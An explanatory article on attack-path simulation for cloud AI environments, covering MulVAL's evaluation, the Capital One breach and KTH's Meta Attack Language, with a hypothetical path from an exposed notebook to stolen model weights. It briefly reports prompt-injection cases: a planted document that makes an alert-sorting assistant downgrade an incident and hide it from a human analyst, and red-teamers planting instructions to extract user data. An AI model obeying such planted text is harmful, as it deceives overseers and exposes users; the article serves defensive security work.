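# Simulated attack-path analysis for validating the security of cloud AI environments

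## Attack paths and the ways of testing a cloud AI environment

Attack-path analysis assesses the security of a computing environment. A program builds a model of the environment and searches it for attack paths, which are sequences of steps an attacker could take from an entry point to something valuable. Microsoft, which sells such a program to cloud customers, describes a path as starting at an external entry point, such as a vulnerable machine exposed to the internet. The path continues through the permissions of whatever identity the attacker obtains there and ends at a critical target, such as a database of sensitive records.

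Researchers have modelled attacks this way since the 1990s. The method is easier to apply in the cloud, where customers rent computers and storage from a provider such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, because the provider already keeps a machine-readable record of machines, network rules and permissions. A program can read that record, rebuild the model and repeat the search several times a day. Google Cloud markets its version as "virtual red teaming", after the red teams that organisations hire to attack their systems as a real adversary would.

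An attacker who follows such a path may reach a large model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without having paid to train it. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) lists the theft of weights, training methods and personal medical information among the traditional security risks that AI makes worse.

### What the environment contains

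Data stores hold the training data and the finished weights, usually in buckets, which are containers for files. Training clusters are groups of machines that work on one model together. Engineers do much of their work in notebooks, which are web pages where they write code and run it on a machine in the cloud. A model registry tracks the versions of each trained model, and serving endpoints are the addresses where applications send requests. Many companies also run agents, which are programs in which a model chooses actions and calls other software to carry them out. All of these are ordinary computing resources and have the usual weaknesses. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Raouf, 2026) gives an insecure model repository and an overprivileged service account as examples of how familiar kinds of attack can compromise an AI system.

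A service account is an identity that software uses in place of a person. It is part of identity and access management (IAM), the cloud's system of rules about who may do what to which resource. In Google Cloud, a rule joins a principal (the identity), a role (a bundle of permissions) and a resource. IAM checks every action beforehand and blocks it if the principal lacks the necessary permission. The principals in Google Cloud's *IAM principals* include people, service accounts and service agents, which are service accounts that Google creates and manages so that one of its services can act in a customer's project. Each AI agent also automatically receives its own identity.

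According to Google Cloud's documentation, when an operator attaches a service account to a machine, every program on that machine can act with the account's rights. This spares programmers from storing passwords in their code, but an intruder who runs a program on the machine gets the same rights, which can be broad. A notebook's service account needs access to whatever other cloud resources the notebook uses, and an administrator in a hurry may grant it access to everything. In Google Cloud organisations created before May 3, 2024, the service account that machines receive by default may automatically hold the Editor role, which allows changes to most of a project's resources. Google recommends disabling this automatic grant, which is off by default in newer organisations.

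### Four steps from a notebook to the weights

Suppose a company trains a language model in Google Cloud. An engineer runs a notebook server on a virtual machine and opens it to the internet so that a partner firm can look at results. The notebook software is a few months out of date, and its login page has a known flaw. The machine runs under a service account that has permission to read every bucket in the project, including the one that holds the model's weights.

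1. The attacker finds the server from the internet and uses the flaw to get past the login page. A notebook runs whatever code its user types, so the attacker can now run programs on the machine.
2. One of those programs sends a request to the metadata service, an internal address from which a program on a cloud machine can obtain the credentials of the identity attached to that machine. The reply contains a token, a temporary pass for the service account.
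3. The attacker sends the token to the storage service with a request for a list of the project's buckets. IAM checks the service account's role, which permits reading, and the request goes through.
4. The attacker copies the weights to a computer elsewhere.

Everything works as designed after the first step. Google Cloud's sample code requests a token from the metadata service and uses it to call the storage service, and Datadog Security Labs describes this arrangement as a way to avoid leaving long-lived keys on a machine. Google offers an older, additional limit, access scopes, on what programs on a machine may request, but the default scopes include read access to storage, which is all a thief needs to steal weights.

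A scanner, a tool that checks resources for known weaknesses, would probably report three weaknesses, or findings, here: a server open to the internet, outdated notebook software, and a service account with more rights than it needs. Each looks tolerable alone. Many servers are safely open to the internet behind a sound login, and a flawed login page does little harm on a machine outsiders can't reach. The service account's extra rights do no harm as long as only the company's own code uses them.

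Google Cloud's *Toxic combinations and chokepoints overview* calls a set of weaknesses a toxic combination when together they open a whole path to a high-value asset, a resource that the defender has marked as worth protecting. Ordinary severity ratings miss these combinations because they grade one flaw at a time. An expert interviewed in BetaNews's *Why exposure validation is essential to cybersecurity resilience* (2025) gave the example of a vulnerability rated 9.8 out of 10 that no attacker can exploit in a particular environment, while several moderate bugs can be chained together to break in.

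The company can break this path by repairing any one of the three weaknesses. The most useful repair depends on what else the company runs. Suppose it has attached the same service account to forty training machines and to the server behind its public endpoint. An attacker who breaks into any of them can reach the same buckets. The account is a chokepoint, a resource or weakness through which many attack paths pass. Narrowing its role closes all of these paths, while patching the notebook closes only one. In a similar case reported by Google Cloud, a customer's attack-path simulation showed that one service account could reach more than 500 storage buckets, many with confidential customer information. The security team limited the account to the buckets it needed.

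An attack graph shows all the modelled steps, and what each of them requires, in one diagram from which a program extracts the attack paths. Wachter (2023) compared 70 named types in *Graph Models for Cybersecurity*, and their conventions differ. In some, each node is a condition, such as "the attacker can run code on the notebook machine", and each arrow is an exploit that leads from one condition to the next. In others, each node is an exploit, a whole machine or the complete state of the network.

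Where arrows meet, the next step may require all of the preceding conditions or only one of them. Running code on the notebook machine requires both an open route from the internet and the flaw in the login page, so removing either prevents it. An attacker can get the token from any of the forty-odd machines, so protecting one of them leaves the rest. Damodaran and Rowe (2025), in *Automated Repeatable Adversary Threat Emulation with Effects Language (EL)*, call these conjunctive and disjunctive joins, respectively. A chokepoint typically lies just after a disjunctive join, where many alternative paths have merged and a single repair stops them all.

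### Four kinds of test

Security teams have several ways of looking for trouble in such an environment, and they differ most plainly in what they touch.

A scanner examines resources one at a time, compares their software versions and settings with lists of known problems, and returns findings. Allahbakhsh and colleagues stress that a finding is not automatically a compromise, and that someone must still establish whether an attacker could use the weakness under realistic assumptions and gain something by it.

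Attack-path simulation uses a model that combines security findings with network connections and permissions. A virtual attacker then tries to find a way through the model. The running system stays untouched, so the search can include steps that would be too risky to try in production. *Attack Simulations for Defense*, from the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, calls the method "a virtual thought experiment replicating many parallel penetration tests". It argues that even an assessor who has found every weakness still has the complex task of working out how they combine. KTH's simulations also estimate how long an attacker would need, while Google Cloud's produce exposure scores, which rank assets and findings by risk. Both kinds of output are hypothetical. Google Cloud's *Attack exposure scores and attack paths* warns that a simulated path is not evidence of an actual attack,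 and that an empty result does not mean there is no risk, because the simulations leave out insiders and flaws that nobody has yet discovered.

Attack emulation safely carries out known attack techniques on a running system or a copy of it. Many emulations draw on ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that real attackers have used, maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. Vendors often sell emulation products as "breach and attack simulation", which is confusing because the products act on real machines. Damodaran and Rowe, who work at MITRE, explain why an attack that works on paper can fail in emulation. A command may lack something it needs to run, a defence may block it, an administrator may have patched the flaw, or a heavily loaded machine may upset the timing. They recommend checking the conditions for each step as late as possible, because a defender may have removed the foothold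 that an earlier step created.

People carry out both red team exercises and penetration tests. The US standards institute NIST defines a *red team exercise* as a simulated attempt by an adversary to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes under real-world conditions. The organisation usually gives its defenders no warning. A *penetration test* typically has a narrower scope agreed in advance, and NIST notes that most such tests look for combinations of vulnerabilities that give more access than a single one would. Human testers can improvise and try attacks that few cloud models include, such as phoning the help desk. They are also expensive and slow, so an organisation whose cloud changes every hour may run a red team exercise only once a year.

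### Red teaming a model and red teaming its surroundings

In AI, "red teaming" often means that people or programs write prompts to provoke a model into harmful or incorrect answers. In 2023, analysts at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that some experts think this resembles stress testing of software more than traditional cyber red teaming. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that the practice still concentrates on flaws in individual models and neglects the systems around them.

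AI red teaming and cyber red teaming have developed separately. Sinha and colleagues recorded which attack stages appeared in 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming. None of the cyber papers described a team exploiting an AI component, and the AI papers reported no scanning, no vulnerability analysis and no exploitation of conventional software. Some researchers defend the separation, arguing that AI is fundamentally different from other software and that cybersecurity habits would impose the wrong structure on a young field. Sinha and colleagues answer that attackers take the path of least resistance, whether it runs through AI components or conventional software, and that components which are safe individually can be unsafe in combination. That answer seems right for stolen weights, because the notebook path involves no prompts to the model and a team that tests only prompts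 would never find it.

A search over machines and permissions alone can also miss an attack. Allahbakhsh and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that sorts security alerts. An attacker plants instructions in a document that the assistant later retrieves. The assistant follows them, downgrading a serious incident and failing to pass it on to a human analyst. The search would find nothing wrong, because the attacker has stolen no credentials and broken into no server.

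Real attacks can mix the two. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes an operation in which Microsoft's AI red team used crafted prompts to discover a product's internal functions. The team then planted instructions that made the product generate a script to call those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. In the team's experience, tests that ignore databases and other cloud resources will probably miss important weaknesses.

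Demand is growing for tests that cover both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on. In the study behind *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society ranked specifications for rigorous red teaming of AI systems "and their supporting infrastructure" second among the most cost-effective measures the field could take. Irregular, which employs Gekker and helped design the study, sells red teaming, a conflict of interest that the paper discloses.

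### Three questions inside "validation"

Vendors and consultants say that tests like these "validate" security, but the word can cover several tasks. *How to Manage Cybersecurity Threats, Not Episodes* (Panetta, 2023), an article for the research firm Gartner, includes three in a single "validate" step: confirming that attackers could exploit a vulnerability, analysing every pathway to the asset, and finding out whether the response plan is fast and substantial enough. It helps to ask about each task separately.

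Whether an attack path through the notebook server exists depends on whether the internet can reach the machine, which software version it runs, and what its service account is allowed to read. These are configuration details, so a model of the environment can show whether the path exists if the model is complete and up to date.

The published flaw might work only with a setting that this server doesn't use. To find out whether an attacker could exploit it, someone has to try it on the server or on a faithful copy.

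Sound permissions do not show whether anyone would notice the attack and stop it. The token request looks like any other. An unusually large download from the weights bucket could set off an alert, but the alert is of little use if the person on duty does not read it until the next morning. A team that responds quickly can make up for poor permissions.

| Test | Does a path exist? | Can an attacker carry it out? | Would anyone notice and stop it? |
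|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner | Supplies single links only | Rarely tried | Not tested |
| Attack-path simulation | Yes, as far as the model is accurate | Assumed from known techniques | Not tested |
| Attack emulation | Tries steps chosen beforehand | Yes, for the techniques it runs | Alerts, and sometimes the staff's response |
| Red team | Only the paths the team looks for | Yes, for the paths it takes | Yes, if the defenders have no warning |

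Product literature seldom separates these questions. Tenable, in *Improving precision in CTEM*, defines validation as continuous, automated evidence that an attack is feasible, which mostly concerns whether an attacker could carry it out. Microsoft uses "validate" for a scan that checks whether outsiders can reach an exposed resource. On the notebook path, that scan would confirm that the server is open to the internet but would not test the other links, which would still rest on the model.

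## MulVAL: attack graphs built by logic and tested against real attackers

MulVAL is a program that builds attack graphs by logical deduction. Researchers at Princeton University published it in 2005, and others have since built on it. In November 2012, two teams of Swedish security specialists spent two days breaking into test networks, and researchers compared their successes with MulVAL's predictions. The predictions were poor, for reasons that still matter to anyone who relies on simulated attack paths.

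### The cost of listing every state

Security analysts long drew attack graphs by hand. *Tools for Generating and Analyzing Attack Graphs* (Sheyner and Wing, 2004) reproduces one drawn by a red team at Sandia National Laboratories, an American government laboratory, and describes such graphs as filling a whiteboard from floor to ceiling. Phillips and Swiler, two Sandia researchers, had already proposed having a program draw them in *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis* (1998). According to Swiler's companion paper, *A graph-based network-vulnerability analysis system*, the program needs a database of common attacks broken into small steps, a description of the network, and a profile of the attacker. It matches these against each other and produces a graph in which each node is a stage of an attack. An analyst can then look for the paths most likely to succeed, or those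 that require the least effort from the attacker.

Sheyner and Wing used model checking, which checks whether a system can ever enter a forbidden condition. In their model, a state records everything relevant about the network and the intruder at one moment, and each action by the intruder leads to another state. The analyst writes down a security property, such as that the intruder never gets root access (full administrative control) on the web server. The program follows the possible sequences of actions, and those that violate the property make up the attack graph. Sheyner and Wing say that the graph misses no attack and contains no false ones, but that guarantee applies to the model, which may differ from a real network.

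The difficulty is that a state made up of *n* yes-or-no facts can take up to 2ⁿ forms, because each additional fact doubles the number of combinations. Sheyner and Wing's small example has five such facts for each host, or machine, so the company's three hosts allow 2¹⁵, or 32,768, combinations, not counting the firewall settings or the intruder's privileges.

Many combinations can never occur, but enough can to make the graph very large. Suppose that twenty machines face the internet and each has its own flaw. An attacker might have broken into any subset of them, which gives 2²⁰ states, slightly more than a million. The graph also contains a separate route for every order in which the attacker could break into them, although the order doesn't matter to the defender.

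Ou, Boyer and McQueen (2006), in *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation*, tried Sheyner's tool on a network of only 10 hosts with five vulnerabilities each. It took about 15 minutes and produced a graph with 10 million edges. Phillips and Swiler had run into the same problem with graph size and tried to remove duplicate paths, but Ou's team found no performance figures in the Phillips and Swiler paper. They also cite a survey by Lippmann and Ingols, which found that no existing system had analysed a network of more than 20 hosts.

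### Deriving privileges from facts and rules

*MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) represents what is known about a network as separate facts, and what is known about attacks as rules for deriving new facts, instead of tracking whole states. Both are written in Datalog, a simple logic language.

Some of the facts come from a scanner on each machine, which reports that machine's known flaws and the services it runs. Others come from firewall settings, which show which machines can connect to which, and from a public database of what each flaw allows an attacker to do. The administrator adds the users, the location of important data and a policy on who may read or change it. The rules describe general attack methods, such as exploiting a network service or planting a malicious program in a shared folder, so a newly published flaw usually adds facts but no new rule. MulVAL applies the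 rules until they produce no new facts, then checks whether the attacker has gained any access that the policy forbids.

This works because of an assumption called monotonicity. *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* (Ammann et al., 2002) defines it to mean that none of an attacker's actions interferes with their ability to take any other action. An attacker who has gained a privilege never loses it, so MulVAL can derive each privilege once, keep it for the rest of the analysis and ignore the order of the steps. For the twenty machines above, it would derive 40 privileges (reaching each machine, and running code on each) instead of enumerating a million states.

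The number of facts generally grows polynomially with the size of the network, or no faster than some fixed power of the number of machines. Ou and colleagues analysed a synthetic network of 2,000 hosts in 15.8 seconds on an ordinary PC of the time. Scanning took longer, about four minutes per machine, but the machines can run their scans at the same time.

Real attacks break the assumption, because an exploit can crash the program it targets and a defender can cancel a stolen password. Ignoring these setbacks overestimates the attacker, which is safer than underestimating them. In their 2006 paper, Ou and colleagues argue that even attacks with such side effects are nearly always caused by the network's configuration, so a tool that looks for bad configurations can leave the side effects out.

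### A small example

The notebook server from the previous section can serve as an illustration. Suppose it can connect to a training machine, and that both machines have flaws that let anyone who can reach them over the network run code. Two simplified rules cover the attack:

```
runCode(attacker, H)   :- canReach(attacker, H), hasFlaw(H).
canReach(attacker, H2) :- runCode(attacker, H1), connects(H1, H2).
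```

The sign `:-` means "if", the commas between conditions mean "and", and H, H1 and H2 stand for any machine. By the first rule, an attacker can run code on a machine if the attacker can reach it and it has a flaw. By the second, an attacker who can run code on one machine can reach any other machine to which it connects. There are four facts about the network:

```
connects(internet, notebook).
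hasFlaw(notebook).
connects(notebook, trainer).
hasFlaw(trainer).
```

The attacker starts with a computer on the internet, so `runCode(attacker, internet)` is true from the beginning. The derivation then takes four steps:

1. The internet connects to the notebook server, so the attacker can reach it.
2. The notebook server has a flaw, so the attacker can run code on it.
3. The notebook server connects to the training machine, so the attacker can reach that too.
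4. The training machine has a flaw, so the attacker can run code there.

No rule yields anything further, and the program stops.

In the attack graph, each application of a rule becomes an AND node, which needs all its conditions, and each privilege becomes an OR node, which needs only one. Zhang, Ou and colleagues label the nodes this way in *An empirical study of a vulnerability metric aggregation method* (2011). So far each privilege can be gained in only one way, so removing any one of the four facts protects the training machine.

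Now suppose an administrator opens the training machine to the internet, adding the fact `connects(internet, trainer)`. An attacker can then gain the privilege "can reach the training machine" in two ways, through the notebook server or directly from the internet. Patching the notebook server no longer protects the training machine, but patching the training machine closes both paths.

MulVAL's actual rules include more detail, such as the port a program listens on and the account it runs under. An attacker who exploits a program gains the rights of that account. To follow the attack as far as the model weights, one could add a rule that anyone who runs code on a cloud machine also gains the rights of the machine's service account.

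Deriving privileges takes little computation, but listing every path to them can still take a lot. The first version of MulVAL could print separate paths, and on a real network of 20 machines there were far too many. The version that Ou and colleagues published in 2006 stores each privilege once, as a node shared by all the paths through it. It produced complete graphs for 1,000 fully connected machines on a PC with one gigabyte of memory.

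### What administrators could do with it

Ou and colleagues ran MulVAL on part of a network with 700 users. The scanner found four vulnerabilities on the workstations, but an outsider could get in through only one, in an image-handling library. The other three were in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and an attacker could exploit them only after gaining access to the machine. The administrators patched only the library, so they didn't have to restart machines that had been running for months.

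That was a sensible use of the tool, provided the scanner had found every way in. An intruder who entered through a flaw the scanner had missed could have used the kernel flaws to take full control.

MulVAL partly addresses this worry. An administrator can add hypothetical flaws to check whether the network would still be safe if one or two programs had unreported vulnerabilities. For 1,000 hosts running 20 kinds of software, MulVAL tested each hypothetical flaw alone in 12 seconds and every pair in 273 seconds.

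The 2005 version also had no rules for flaws that only leak or alter data. Ou and colleagues could still reason about 84% of the Red Hat Linux vulnerabilities in the catalogue they used, and they considered the omission acceptable because attackers who chain several steps mostly want to run code. The omission would matter more to a company guarding model weights, since a thief may need only one flaw that exposes the right file.

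### Two days of attacks

Early evaluations of MulVAL concentrated on speed, but Zhang and colleagues used daily scans of seven Windows servers at Kansas State University to calculate how likely an attacker was to break into each. One server with 67 vulnerabilities in four applications scored 0.99, while another with four vulnerabilities in two applications scored 0.89. The system administrator thought that many flaws in one application add less risk than the same number spread over many applications, so the researchers grouped flaws by application. The scores became 0.98 and 0.73, which agreed better with the administrator's judgement. Nobody attacked the servers, so this agreement was the only evidence that the new scores were better.

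In *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*, Sommestad and Sandström (2015) compared MulVAL's output with actual break-ins. They knew of no earlier test of this kind. They used an exercise with more than a thousand virtual machines. The monitored targets were 199 of these machines, which belonged to eight fictitious organisations. Some organisations had a handful of computers, while others had several network segments separated by firewalls. The machines ran various versions of Windows and Linux with common office and server software. The organisers made them more vulnerable than a typical company's computers to give the attackers something to do, and some had not been updated for a decade.

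Scripts simulated employees by sending emails, browsing websites and opening files in patterns taken from the records of 17 real users. They also clicked every link and opened every attachment they received, which made them easy to attack.

One attacking team came from the Swedish Defence Research Agency, where Sommestad worked, and the other from a unit of the Swedish armed forces. Both used only publicly available tools and known exploits. From noon on a Tuesday until noon on Thursday, they searched the networks for secret keys without knowing which machines held them. They logged 134 attempts to break in and gained full administrative control of 40 machines.

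Sommestad and Sandström gave MulVAL good information about the networks. They took the configuration from the files used to create the machines, and the permitted connections from the firewall settings. They marked the machines with scripted users as having "incompetent" users, MulVAL's label for people who fall for tricks. The vulnerabilities came from repeated scans with Nexpose, a commercial scanner. MulVAL returned 495,360 attack paths. The researchers then sorted the 199 machines by whether MulVAL had found a way to gain full control of them:

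| MulVAL's prediction | Taken over | Not taken over | Share taken over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible to take over (80 machines) | 6 | 74 | 8% |
| Impossible to take over (119 machines) | 34 | 85 | 29% |

The attackers were more than three times as likely to take over a machine that MulVAL had classed as impossible as one it had classed as possible. Of the 40 machines they took over, six were among the 80 that MulVAL had classed as possible. A random selection of 80 would have included about 16 on average.

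The scoring was slightly harsh. In three of the 34 misses, MulVAL had found a route to the machine, but not through the flaw the attackers exploited. Counting these three as correct would change the rates to about 11% and 27%, but the first would still be lower than the second when it should be higher.

### Why the predictions failed

The first cause was the scanner, Nexpose, which had not reported the vulnerabilities that the attackers used to take over all 34 of the "impossible" machines. Nexpose missed CVE-2008-4250, a Windows flaw that had been public for years and accounted for 24 of the 40 machines taken over in the exercise.

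When Sommestad and Sandström added the missing vulnerabilities by hand, MulVAL recognised only seven more of the 34 machines. It still classed the other 27 as impossible to control fully, because it treated every attack over the network as giving the intruder only an ordinary user's rights, when these vulnerabilities give full control at once. After the researchers corrected this too, MulVAL predicted all 40 successes according to the paper's results, or all but one according to its conclusion.

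The mistake about user rights looks repairable. The rule Ou and colleagues published in 2005 gives the attacker the rights of whichever account runs the flawed program, so the method doesn't require a fixed, low level of rights. Sommestad and Sandström suggest estimating the level from public vulnerability data or assuming the worst.

Assuming the worst, however, produces many false alarms. With the missing vulnerabilities added and any foothold counted as a success, MulVAL also covered all 40 machines, but it predicted break-ins on most of the machines that had not been broken into. Marking nearly every machine as vulnerable misses few attacks but gives an administrator little help in deciding what to repair first.

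The 74 machines that MulVAL wrongly predicted would be compromised are weaker evidence against it than its 34 misses, where an attacker did what MulVAL had ruled out. An attacker may fail to compromise a vulnerable machine because of limited time, bad luck or a preference for another target. The teams often guessed passwords, emailed malicious attachments or attacked web applications, and they rarely tried a reliable exploit from one of MulVAL's paths. Another team with another week might have compromised many of the 74.

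Sommestad and Sandström partly accept the objection that the exercise tested the Nexpose scanner rather than MulVAL. They reply that researchers had promoted attack graphs precisely because a program could build them from scanner output without human help. They also cite an earlier study in which scanners found only about half of the vulnerabilities in a network. Scanner errors also don't fully explain the result, because the corrected scans still left 27 of the 40 successes unpredicted.

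### What an old exercise can show about current products

The percentages do not carry over to a cloud product in 2026, because they come from one version of one tool, using data from one scanner, on office networks full of outdated software. The 199 machines are also less informative than they seem, since so many were compromised through the same flaw, CVE-2008-4250. If Nexpose had recognised that flaw and MulVAL had read it correctly, the table would have looked very different. Sommestad and Sandström ask for caution and further tests, although they expect similar results from other academic tools that work in the same way.

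The reason for MulVAL's failure is also relevant to cloud products. In 2012, MulVAL had accurate information about the network but not about vulnerabilities. Cloud products can draw on the provider's own records, but a better record of permissions does not supply the missing information about vulnerabilities.

On the path from the notebook to the weights, a program can look up everything the last three steps require, but the first step depends on a scanner detecting the flaw in the login page. If the scanner misses it, a search that starts from the internet finds no path, even though the overprivileged service account is still there. A customer should therefore trust the product more when it reports a path than when it reports none.

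The exercise also doesn't show whether ranking the paths helps. MulVAL produced almost half a million paths in no order of importance, while current products list the most urgent paths first. To judge a ranking, someone would have to compare its top paths with the ones attackers actually took.

### Do severity scores predict how long an attack takes?

Many rankings start from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard that produces ratings such as 9.8 out of 10. In *Empirical Analysis of System-Level Vulnerability Metrics through Actual Attacks*, Holm, Ekstedt and Andersson (2012) checked whether such scores are related to the time to compromise, which is how long an attacker needs to break into a system. They reconstructed 34 successful attacks from an international exercise with more than 100 participants, using network traffic and the logs of attackers and observers.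 They then compared the times to compromise with the results of 18 ways of combining a system's vulnerability scores into one number.

CVSS data alone did not accurately reflect the time to compromise. Combinations that used more of the data did better, and considering all of a system's vulnerabilities was more promising than considering only the worst one, which is evidence against the common practice of judging a machine by its highest score. Because the study covers only successful attacks, it cannot show whether the scores distinguish systems that get compromised from those that resist attack. Its findings are also a reason to ask for evidence behind any simulation that estimates attack times, as KTH's do.

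### Later simulations

In *Identification of Attack Paths Using Kill Chain and Attack Graphs*, Sadlek, Čeleda and Tovarňák (2022) extended MulVAL further with rules drawn from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, including rules for guessing passwords, one of the methods the Swedish teams had used. They also added countermeasures, so that a strong password policy blocks guessing. They cite Kaynar's criticism that attack-graph generators can create unrealistic paths because they simplify how applications depend on one another. Their validation used a phishing case.

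Comparing the accuracy of different simulations is hard, partly because researchers mean different things by "simulation". When Engström and Lagerström (2022) reviewed the field in *Two decades of cyberattack simulations*, they first had to settle on a definition of a cyberattack simulation. KTH's description of the project calls the literature "scattered without a common language". Some simulations follow an attacker's specific steps, as MulVAL does. Others model the broader behaviour of attackers and defenders, or predict the damage an attack will cause. Simulations of specific steps can be compared with break-ins like the Swedish one, but testing a forecast of damage requires a record of what attacks cost.

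In cloud environments, an intruder with the right permissions can create and delete machines, so the set of objects in the graph changes during the attack. MulVAL's designers did not face this problem. Engström's doctoral dissertation at KTH, *Modeling and Simulating Cyberattacks with Dynamic Graphs* (2026), describes such attacks as underrepresented and introduces a modelling language for them. Engström tested it on three cloud penetration-testing scenarios that require the attacker to create and destroy resources, and the search solved them with nearly optimal results. This shows that the search can solve exercises designed to have a solution. The Swedish test of MulVAL was harder because MulVAL had to predict where attackers would succeed on 199 machines, most of which they never managed to take over.

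## Simulating attacks on Amazon's cloud: the KTH models and the Capital One breach

In March 2019, an intruder copied data on about 100 million people who had applied for credit cards from Capital One, an American bank that rented servers and storage from Amazon. The intruder went from a badly configured web server to credentials from the metadata service, and then to the storage buckets, much the same path as the imagined one from the notebook to the weights. Later that year, Pontus Johnson, a professor at KTH, opened his slides, *Cyber Security Assessment with Attack Simulations* (2019), with an informal attack graph of the theft. He then introduced his group's program, which would produce such graphs for customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud. Unlike MulVAL, the program also estimates how long an attacker would need.

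### From a firewall to the customer records

The server ran a web application firewall, a program that inspects web requests before they reach the applications behind it. It acted as a proxy, as the Cloud Security Alliance explains in *Cloud Penetration Testing the Capital One Breach*, which means that it accepted requests on behalf of other programs and passed them on. Federal prosecutors charged Paige Thompson with the theft, and the US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States v. Paige A. Thompson* (2021), sets out the sequence:

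1. Thompson wrote and ran scanners that searched the public side of AWS customers' servers for firewalls that let commands from outside through.
2. She sent commands to the misconfigured servers and got back security credentials for the customers' accounts or roles. A role in AWS is an identity that a person or machine can take on temporarily, much as a machine in Google Cloud acts as its service account.
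3. She used the credentials to list the customers' buckets.
4. She copied the buckets that the credentials could open to a server in her home. The indictment dates one command to copy Capital One's data to March 22.

The second step relied on server-side request forgery, in which an outsider tricks a server into sending a request that the outsider could not send directly. The metadata service accepts requests from the machine that hosts the firewall but not from the internet. The firewall relayed the outsider's request and returned the reply. According to Krebs on Security's *What We Can Learn from the Capital One Hack* (2019), the firewall's role allowed it to list the files in any bucket and read each of them.

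Wiz, a cloud security company, names two root causes in *Capital One incident March 2019*: the forgery flaw and the excessive permissions. The damage depended on both, because a sound firewall would have kept outsiders from obtaining the credentials and a narrower role would have left the stolen credentials with little access. The intruder took nearly 30 gigabytes of data. Amazon has since added a second version of the metadata service, which requires a program to fetch a session token before it asks for credentials. A proxy that only relays simple requests usually can't fetch that token.

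Capital One was not unusually careless. According to the indictment, there were more than 30 victims, among them a public research university and a company that sells protection against data threats. Krebs on Security describes the technique as well known, and the Cloud Security Alliance's testing playbook covers it. But the playbook also covers 94 other attack vectors, concerns and test cases, and a bank would have to consider all of them for every machine and role it has. Johnson's slides quote two podcast hosts who had discussed the breach that July. They thought highly of Capital One's engineers and blamed the complexity of Amazon's products.

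### The Meta Attack Language

KTH handles this complexity by having a few experts describe once how attacks work on each kind of component. A program then applies that knowledge to every customer's system. The experts write their descriptions in the Meta Attack Language (MAL), which Johnson, Lagerström and Ekstedt (2018) introduced in *A Meta Language for Threat Modeling and Attack Simulations*. MAL is a language for making other languages, each of which defines the types of component found in a particular environment and the attacks possible on them. One might cover Amazon's cloud and another office networks.

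Such a language has four ingredients, which Hacks, Lagerström and Ritter (2021) explain in *Towards Automated Attack Simulations of BPMN-based Processes*. Asset types are kinds of component, such as a machine or a password. Associations are the ways in which assets can relate to each other. Attack steps belong to an asset type and lead to further steps, on the same asset or an associated one. Defences block attack steps. A much simplified language for the Capital One breach could look like this:

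```
asset Machine {
  | receiveRequest
      -> queryMetadata
  # metadataProtection
      -> queryMetadata
  & queryMetadata
      -> role.assume
}
asset Role {
  | assume
      -> buckets.read
}
asset Bucket {
  | read
}
associations {
  Machine [machines] * <-- RunsAs --> 1 [role] Role
  Role [readers] * <-- MayRead --> * [buckets] Bucket
}
```

The sign `|` marks an OR step, which needs one of its parents (the steps that lead to it), and `&` marks an AND step, which needs all of them, as in a MulVAL graph. The sign `#` marks a defence, which counts as a completed parent when it is switched off. An attacker can therefore query the metadata service only if the machine accepts the attacker's request and the protection is off. `role.assume` is the `assume` step on whichever role the machine runs as.

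This code is generic, so to analyse a particular company such as Capital One, someone (or a program that reads the cloud's records) must list its actual assets and the links between them, such as a firewall machine, the role it runs as and the buckets that role may read. The simulator then gives each asset its own copy of the attack steps defined for its type and joins the copies along the links. One firewall, one role and 500 buckets give 503 attack steps, although the language defines only four. If the company adds a bucket, the simulator adds its attack step without anyone writing a new rule.

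The code on Johnson's slides has the same structure but uses Amazon's vocabulary. A rented machine is an `EC2Instance`, a bucket is an `S3Bucket` associated with the objects stored in it, and assuming an `IAMIdentity` leads to the policies attached to that identity. Asset types can also inherit from more general ones. `EC2Instance` inherits the attack steps of `Instance`, so the expert writes only what is specific to Amazon's machines.

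Researchers have made many such languages, including coreLang, which collects the concepts that most others share. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) uses MAL to define the problem for programs that respond to intrusions. KTH's *The Meta Attack Language (MAL) Simulator* (2026) lets simulated attackers and defenders act on the same model, partly so that researchers can train such programs.

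### How long an attack takes

Each attack step can carry a local time to compromise, the time that the step itself takes once the attacker is able to begin it. From these the program calculates a global time to compromise, counted from the start of the attack. Novokhrestov, Konev and colleagues (2021) give the rule in *System Attack Modeling Techniques Critical Information Infrastructure*. With T for global time and t for local time, it reads:

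- OR step: T(step) = min(T(parent 1), …, T(parent n)) + t(step)
- AND step: T(step) = max(T(parent 1), …, T(parent n)) + t(step)

An OR step can begin as soon as the attacker completes one of its parent steps, while an AND step can begin only after the attacker completes all of them. This rule assumes a rational attacker who always takes the fastest path.

Suppose a company keeps its model weights in a store that an attacker can open in two ways. One is to break into a notebook server and take its credentials. The other is to log in as an engineer, which requires both the engineer's password and a foothold in the company's internal network. The times below are invented and given in days.

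| Attack step | Type | Parents finish on day | Local time | Global time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break into the notebook server | OR | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Take the server's credentials | OR | 12 | 1 | 13 |
| Steal the engineer's password | OR | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Get into the internal network | OR | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Log in as the engineer | AND | 5 and 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Copy the weights | OR | 13 and 9 | 2 | 11 |

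The attacker logs in on day 9, four days before the notebook route would have produced credentials, and has the weights on day 11.

The time an attack step takes can vary, so MAL allows a probability distribution in place of a fixed number. The program then runs a Monte Carlo simulation. It repeatedly draws a random local time for every step, applies the rule to the whole graph and records the result. The recorded results approximate the distribution of the global time.

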